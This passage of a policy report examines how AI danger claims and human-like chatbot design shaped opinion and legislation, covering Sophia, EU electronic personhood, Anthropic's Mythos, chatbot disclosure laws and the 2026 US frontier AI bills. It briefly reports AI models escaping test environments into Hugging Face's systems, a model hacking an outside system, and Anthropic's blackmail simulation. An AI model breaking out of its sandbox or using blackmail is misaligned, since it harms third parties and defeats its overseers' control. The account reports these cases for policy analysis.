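Readers became more negative about AI after reading Hou and colleagues' danger text, which included Anthropic's account of the blackmail simulation, whereas critics would expect such a text to make people admire the technology. The experiment didn't measure trust in Anthropic, and readers saw the company's extract alongside others, so it can't show whether people believe a warning more or less when it comes from the company that makes the AI. Researchers could test this by attributing the same warning to a company, a university or a government institute.

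Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the accusation of distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This counts against the simplest version of Bender's argument, that frightened readers forget about bias or exploited workers. Warnings of catastrophe could still take up limited news space and legislative hearings that would otherwise go to present harms.

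## Effects on lawmaking and regulation

A law that follows an exaggerated claim is not necessarily a result of it. Three checks help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. The claim, or a belief it encourages, appears in the official record, such as a resolution, a sponsor's statement or a minister's letter.
2. Officials met the claim before they acted.
3. They would probably have decided differently without it.

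Nobody can rerun a vote, so saying whether a decision would have differed always requires judgment. A claim that passes all three checks influenced policy, but it may not have misled anyone, since true claims also influence policy.

### Sophia and "electronic persons"

In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it was granting citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a lifelike face built by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong, but gave no legal details. Commentators noticed that Sophia appeared without the headscarf and male guardian that the kingdom then expected of women. The robot often delivered scripted lines. Ben Goertzel, the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that it did not have human-level intelligence, but that a smiling robot face made people feel such intelligence might be near. Yann LeCun compared the show to stage magic.

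The case passes two of the checks. Sophia had already appeared on American television and at the United Nations, and nobody would have offered citizenship to the same software without the face. But there is no sign that officials relied on any claim about what the robot could do. They were using a company's publicity to promote a conference, and may have known what Sophia was. The offer had no known effect on Saudi law.

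The better-known European proposal came eight months earlier, so Sophia cannot have prompted it. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 for a resolution on civil law and robots. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study several ways of compensating people whom robots injure. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Such a robot could itself be liable for damage, much as a company can be. The Parliament worried that if a machine learned after it left the factory, a court might find nobody at fault for what it did.

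In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personhood for robots, and the number of signatories later passed 280. They said the proposal rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots" and on a picture of robots distorted by science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements". They also made a legal objection that did not depend on how capable robots were. They argued that a company has people who represent and direct it, while an electronic person might have nobody, and its maker could avoid liability for the harm it caused.

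The official record partly supports the signatories. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots, and raises the possibility that AI will surpass human intellect. But it also cites sales figures for industrial robots, and it quotes no company's boast. The publicity of 2015 and 2016 came early enough that it could have influenced the resolution. It is unclear whether the Parliament would have left out electronic personality without that publicity, since the puzzle about liability would have remained. The letter is good evidence that experts thought legislators overrated robots, but the signatories did not show where legislators got the idea.

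The Commission left legal personality for robots out of the AI strategy it published in April 2018. In 2019 its expert group on liability concluded that robots did not need legal personality because existing persons or organisations could be held responsible for the harm. In October 2020 the Parliament itself proposed rules stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the companies that supply and use AI. A revised directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whose maker can be liable. If exaggeration steered the Parliament in 2017, it led to a few years of debate but no law.

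### How officials reacted to Mythos

American officials acted on Anthropic's warning about Mythos before anyone had published an independent test of the model. On 7 April 2026, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about the risk from Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television that week and said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out".

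Officials knew about the model before its launch. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, describes a call a week before the launch in which Vice President JD Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms. Anthropic said it had already discussed the model's abilities with US officials. Officials may therefore have seen evidence that remains unpublished.

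The government also had little reason to help Anthropic with its publicity, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and the two sides were in court. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and was unrelated to that dispute.

Calling the meeting before any test was reasonable, because many of the bankers were already in Washington and an exaggerated warning would have taken up an afternoon and led to some extra security checks. Barring a product from sale would need much better evidence, because a mistake would do far more harm.

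In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury and two other agencies began urgent discussions within days of the announcement, according to Stephenson Harwood, but ministers addressed the public only after the AI Security Institute had tested Mythos. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter of 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that the institute had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had previously assessed. They added that the institute estimated the abilities of the leading models were now doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

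Officials described the same evidence differently. A week later the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services, citing the same evaluation, and called Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting weaknesses. A business that received both letters could have formed two quite different ideas of the danger. Kendall and Jarvis's warning made existing advice more urgent but did not change it. As they said themselves, the measures they asked for were ordinary ones, such as discussing security at board level and getting a basic certificate.

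Mythos passes the record and timing checks in both countries, and some evidence from the United States supports the third. Until March 2026 the Trump administration's AI policy centred on winning a race with China and removing rules it saw as obstacles, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Vance had championed that approach, but he grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos (TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*). By May the leading US companies had agreed to let the government test models before release for hacking, biological and chemical weapons risks, and the White House was considering an order that would make approval compulsory, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

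That is the best evidence in any of these cases that a company's danger claim changed policy. But it is weak evidence that the claim distorted policy, because the British tests confirmed the model's skill at attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched part of the result by May. A government would probably have faced the same question within weeks even if it had never heard from Anthropic.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to give the AI Security Institute a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release, and that this caused concern in the British government.

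### Rules on chatbots that seem human

Several governments have acted on human-like presentation itself, mostly because of chatbots that offer companionship.

| Measure | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry, September 2025 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, must explain how they design characters, earn money from engagement, test for harm to children and tell users about risks | An information-gathering study that sets no rules for chatbots |
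| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | A notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; a protocol for users who mention suicide; for known minors, a reminder at least every three hours that it is not human | In force since 1 January 2026; users who suffer harm can sue |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
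| China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI | Services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally must make clear that they are AI and guard against dependence; the draft added a reminder after two hours of unbroken use | Draft in December 2025; final version in force since 15 July 2026 |

California's definition comes closest to regulating anthropomorphism. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features", and excludes ordinary customer-service bots. The European duty is much broader, covering both a bank's help bot and a virtual girlfriend, but it requires much less.

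Congress has moved more slowly. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of which would require better disclosures (Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In June 2026 Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which addresses children's use of chatbots for emotional support (Office of Sen. John Curtis' *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*). Schiff objected that chatbots can put the power of the whole internet "in a humanlike form" before impressionable children (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

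The legislative record therefore clearly includes human-like design, and products designed that way came before the rules. But the California bill followed the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and the mother of one of them campaigned for it. Legislators were responding to what happened in the conversations, and they would probably have acted even if the companies had never advertised.

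Disclosure rules also correct only the belief that the user is talking to a person. Everyone in Schimmelpfennig's experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the friendlier design still seemed more human to them. Weizenbaum's secretary also knew that ELIZA was a program. A notice every three hours may interrupt a long session, but there is little reason to expect it to change a lonely user's feelings about the chatbot or correct a false idea of how reliable its advice is.

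### Hype as a cause of bad policy, and the charge of hype as a tactic

Critics of the industry think exaggerated claims about AI lead legislators to spend their time on imaginary dangers, or lead agencies to buy tools that do not work. The open letter's signatories thought the European Parliament had focused on imaginary dangers.

The evidence on purchases is more concrete. Evolv sold its AI weapon scanners to hundreds of American schools. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 the scanners at one school missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student, and that half of the alarms were false after staff raised the sensitivity. The school would presumably not have bought the scanners if it had known how they would perform. Officials are much harder to mislead when they test a product instead of relying on its marketing. New York City tried the scanners in its subway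 in 2024 before paying for them. In 2,749 scans they found 12 knives and no guns, and raised 118 false alarms. The police said afterwards that they had not signed a contract.

People who want stricter rules think that dismissing AI as hype delays laws the public needs, and that the accusation of "fear-mongering" serves companies that would rather have no rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a technology investor, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Sacks's theory was that frightening stories would produce rules that large companies could afford and start-ups could not.

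The record on California's SB 1047 does not show that dismissing AI's dangers as hype delayed regulation. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safeguards and submit to outside audits, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Several large AI companies opposed it, and some opponents called the dangers hypothetical. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then signed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later, built mainly on transparency. In the veto message, which *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) quotes, Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His official reason for the veto was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, although the opponents' lobbying may have influenced him more than he acknowledged.

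The federal record has a similar gap. The White House defended its hands-off policy by citing the race with China, so it evidently does not think the technology is hype. In the AI Action Plan, which led to the Rytr reversal, the administration objected to burdens on innovation, not to exaggerated claims of danger.

Sacks's theory fits the text of the federal bills poorly, because rules that exempt small firms do not directly protect large ones from competition. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act placed its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, according to ArcaMax, and the July version tied them to spending on AI development. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July version, said that it covered "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and left start-ups alone (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan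 FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*).

Anthropic's own lobbying better supports the charge of regulatory capture, though the company was seeking lighter rules rather than heavier ones. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the main bill then before the House, and thought it might add to the legal difficulty of stopping the release of a dangerous model. After criticism, the company said it would rewrite a clause that overrode some state laws. If Anthropic had been spreading fear to get heavy regulation, it would be unlikely to propose a lighter bill than the one Congress was already considering. The draft looks more like an ordinary attempt by a company to influence rules it expects anyway.

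### The frontier AI bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on the most advanced models that were under consideration at the start of December 2026. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
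|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval required | Models must meet government standards |
| Other main provisions | Least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Liability for what models do to third parties; limits on how fast abilities grow |
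| Status | Not passed | Introduced in early December | Discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months |

The sponsors of these bills point to actual events, not the speculation that the first account implies. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one not yet released, had got out of an internal security test and into the production systems of Hugging Face (TechRepublic, *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*). Two days later two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill requiring large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said that week that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, "reaching systems it was never supposed to touch". In August Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system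 because a testing contractor had set up the test wrongly (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

These disclosures were hardly advertising, since Hugging Face was a real victim. A letter to OpenAI's chief executive from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited reports that the company had taken about a week to notice. When Jacobs spoke in November of models that "hack other companies' systems", she was describing something that had happened (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

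The incidents did not create the bills, however. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed mandatory government testing in the autumn of 2025, before Mythos was public (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published the draft behind the FRONTIER Act on 4 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The file name of the Act's section-by-section summary is dated 21 July, the day of that disclosure, so the disclosure can have had little influence on the text.

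Legislators afterwards became less willing to override state AI laws. The June draft would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), except for state rules on companion chatbots (DLA Piper, *US Federal*). The July bill still promised a single national standard, but by December none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had asked for this in September, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter cited the summer's incidents and accounts from whistleblowers. The incidents may explain the change, as may the November elections, in which the Democrats won back Congress.

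Other provisions depend on forecasts, many of them from the industry. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act shows the clearest influence of an industry warning of any bill. It would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it "responds directly" to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill meets the record and timing checks by its sponsors' own account, and it would probably not exist in this form without the statement. The SAFE AI Act goes further, since its limits on growth in abilities could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Critics can fairly call this part speculative because no such research has yet caused a disaster. But forecasters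 who waited for proof before expecting progress have done badly since 2025, and a rule against a runaway process would be of little use if it were passed afterwards.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued for legislation by citing researchers losing control of AI agents, the warnings of experts and executives, and the fact that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". Only the first of these is independent of what companies choose to say. Schiff also called the situation "science fiction come to life". The 2018 signatories had objected to this kind of language, but Schiff was describing agents that had already misbehaved.

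The record of 2026 gives limited support to the complaint that sceptics are holding up AI legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by 17 September, 11 AI bills had left committee and none had reached the House floor. Two days earlier, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Hawley and Blumenthal pressing leaders for a vote on their bill. But the documented disputes are about state laws, burdens on innovation and who sets the standards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI opposed part of the June draft because it protected people too little. Some members may privately think the danger is hype, but they have fought in public on other grounds.

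The White House, meanwhile, chose voluntary commitments. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies had signed a plan for independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December and have dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If the auditors publish their findings, legislators will be able to check the companies' accounts of their models against them, although the companies will choose the auditors.
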